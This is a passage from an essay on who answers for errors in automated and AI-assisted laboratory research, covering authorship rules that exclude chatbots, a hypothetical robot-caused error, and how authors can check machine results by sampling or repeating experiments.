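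Under one proposal, teams would register the design of an AI system, its training data and their tests before starting an important project. Journals would use special checklists and require access to the code, and funders would ask applicants to explain how people will oversee the work. Registration could be a useful safeguard, since it would have shown readers that the A-Lab's article counted successes by a looser standard than its software did. A checklist would help less with the X-ray patterns, because a reviewer would still need the skill and several free hours to examine them.

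Their evidence that scientists are becoming more sceptical is weaker than they suggest. They cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about false output rose from 51% to 64%. They conclude that experience reduces trust. But the yearly figures do not show whether the same people changed their minds, and the new users may have been worried from the start. Two other surveys they cite, dated 2023 and 2025, both have 232 respondents from American universities and may be the same survey.

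Some of the article's examples also needed checking. It presents the A-Lab as a cautionary tale and then praises a separate success in battery materials, but the reference for that success has the A-Lab paper's original title and many of the same authors. It also credits the Liverpool robot with thousands of experiments, although the robot performed 688. These mistakes don't refute the case for oversight, but they show that human review, which the article itself went through, can miss errors that a reader could find by looking up a reference.

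### Who can be an author

The best-known rules on authorship come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data. She must also have drafted the article or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the whole work. Being accountable means helping to ensure that any question about the work's accuracy or integrity is investigated and resolved.

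An AI system cannot meet that condition. In 2023 the committee told researchers not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of an article. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in many fields, took the same position that year. Researchers may use such tools if they disclose it. The Livermore researchers state that they used two OpenAI models to edit their text and take full responsibility for it. Chemistry and materials journals set their own rules, many of them similar.

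Whether automation staff qualify as authors is less clear. An engineer who turns a protocol into robot steps could meet the first condition, especially if she has to change volumes or waiting times to make it work. She must also help write or revise the article. The medical editors do not want senior researchers to exclude people by denying them that chance, so a principal investigator who relied on the engineer's design should show her the draft. A technician who only loads plates and clears jams would more likely be thanked in the acknowledgements.

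This requirement favours people whose jobs include writing, much as Boyle's authorship hid the work of his assistants. Credit can be broader when the automation team's employer leads the study, as in the GPT-5 paper, where most authors were affiliated with Ginkgo. But an engineer who becomes an author also has to answer for the article, perhaps including biology that she cannot assess.

### Causing an error, preventing it and answering for it

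Suppose a worn gripper drops a vial overnight. A remote operator puts the vial back in its holder, and the run continues. The fall has cracked the cap, so some liquid evaporates and the sample becomes more concentrated. Its reading is the highest of the week, and the scientists publish it as their best result.

| Person or machine | Part in causing the error | Power to prevent it | Duty to answer for the article |
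|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Dropped the vial | None | None |
| Facility manager | Postponed replacing the gripper | Could have replaced it | Only if she is an author |
| Remote operator | Returned the damaged vial | Could have discarded it if he saw the crack or had a rule for dropped vials | Only if he is an author |
| Authors | Treated the reading as sound | Could have repeated the experiment | Yes |

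The manager probably had the best chance to prevent the accident, and she may have to answer for it to her employer or the customer. But a journal would write to the authors, because she does not answer to readers for a conclusion she may never have seen. This may seem unfair, especially in a biofoundry where the manager has become responsible for making experiments work.

The sociologists Kropp and Renner, writing about automation in healthcare, argue that responsibility arises from the way people and digital systems work together, so it cannot belong to any of them separately. This is a persuasive account of the cracked vial, since no single action explains the mistake. It is less helpful to a reader who wants the article corrected, because somebody still has to answer the reader's letter on behalf of the whole group.

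### Whether authors can check what they sign

There are good reasons to hold authors responsible. They chose to use the machine, they receive the credit, and they can decide not to publish. If they could blame the software, they would have less reason to test it. Five of the 16 people in Douglas's study said that automation does not change researchers' responsibilities. Just Tech makes a related point about companies: treating a machine as independent can hide the people who should answer for the harm it does.

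The main objection is that authors may have to vouch for something they have no means of checking. Bainbridge described this problem in plants that use a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person, but still have a person check that the decisions are right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The person cannot follow the calculations as they happen, and if she disagrees with a decision, it is unclear why anyone should prefer her judgement, since the company bought the computer to improve on it.

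Authors are usually better able to catch errors than her operators because they have months before publication. But a supplier may keep its software secret, a biologist may be unable to read the engineer's code, and a robot can produce more data than anyone could examine. Holding authors responsible does not remove these obstacles, so it may identify somebody to blame without preventing many errors.

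Checking a random sample is a partial answer. If a fraction $e$ of the machine's readings are wrong, and an expert who always recognises a wrong reading checks $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one mistake is approximately

$$P = 1 - (1 - e)^n$$

Checking 60 readings at two hours each would take 120 hours. If 5% of the readings are wrong, this gives a 95% chance of finding a mistake. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 45%. So authors can discover that their software often makes mistakes, but they may well miss a rare one such as the cracked vial.

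When a claim rests on one sample, repeating that sample is cheaper and more useful. Ginkgo's staff did this when they prepared GPT-5's best mixtures by hand. In the example, a repeat with an intact vial would have exposed the false result. Authors can also tell readers which results they repeated and which they took from the machine. If the biologists cannot examine the robot's code, an engineer can sign for that part and have the power to delay publication until she is satisfied. The laboratory would still need someone who can make the sample without the robot, which is a practical reason to keep teaching students to work by hand.
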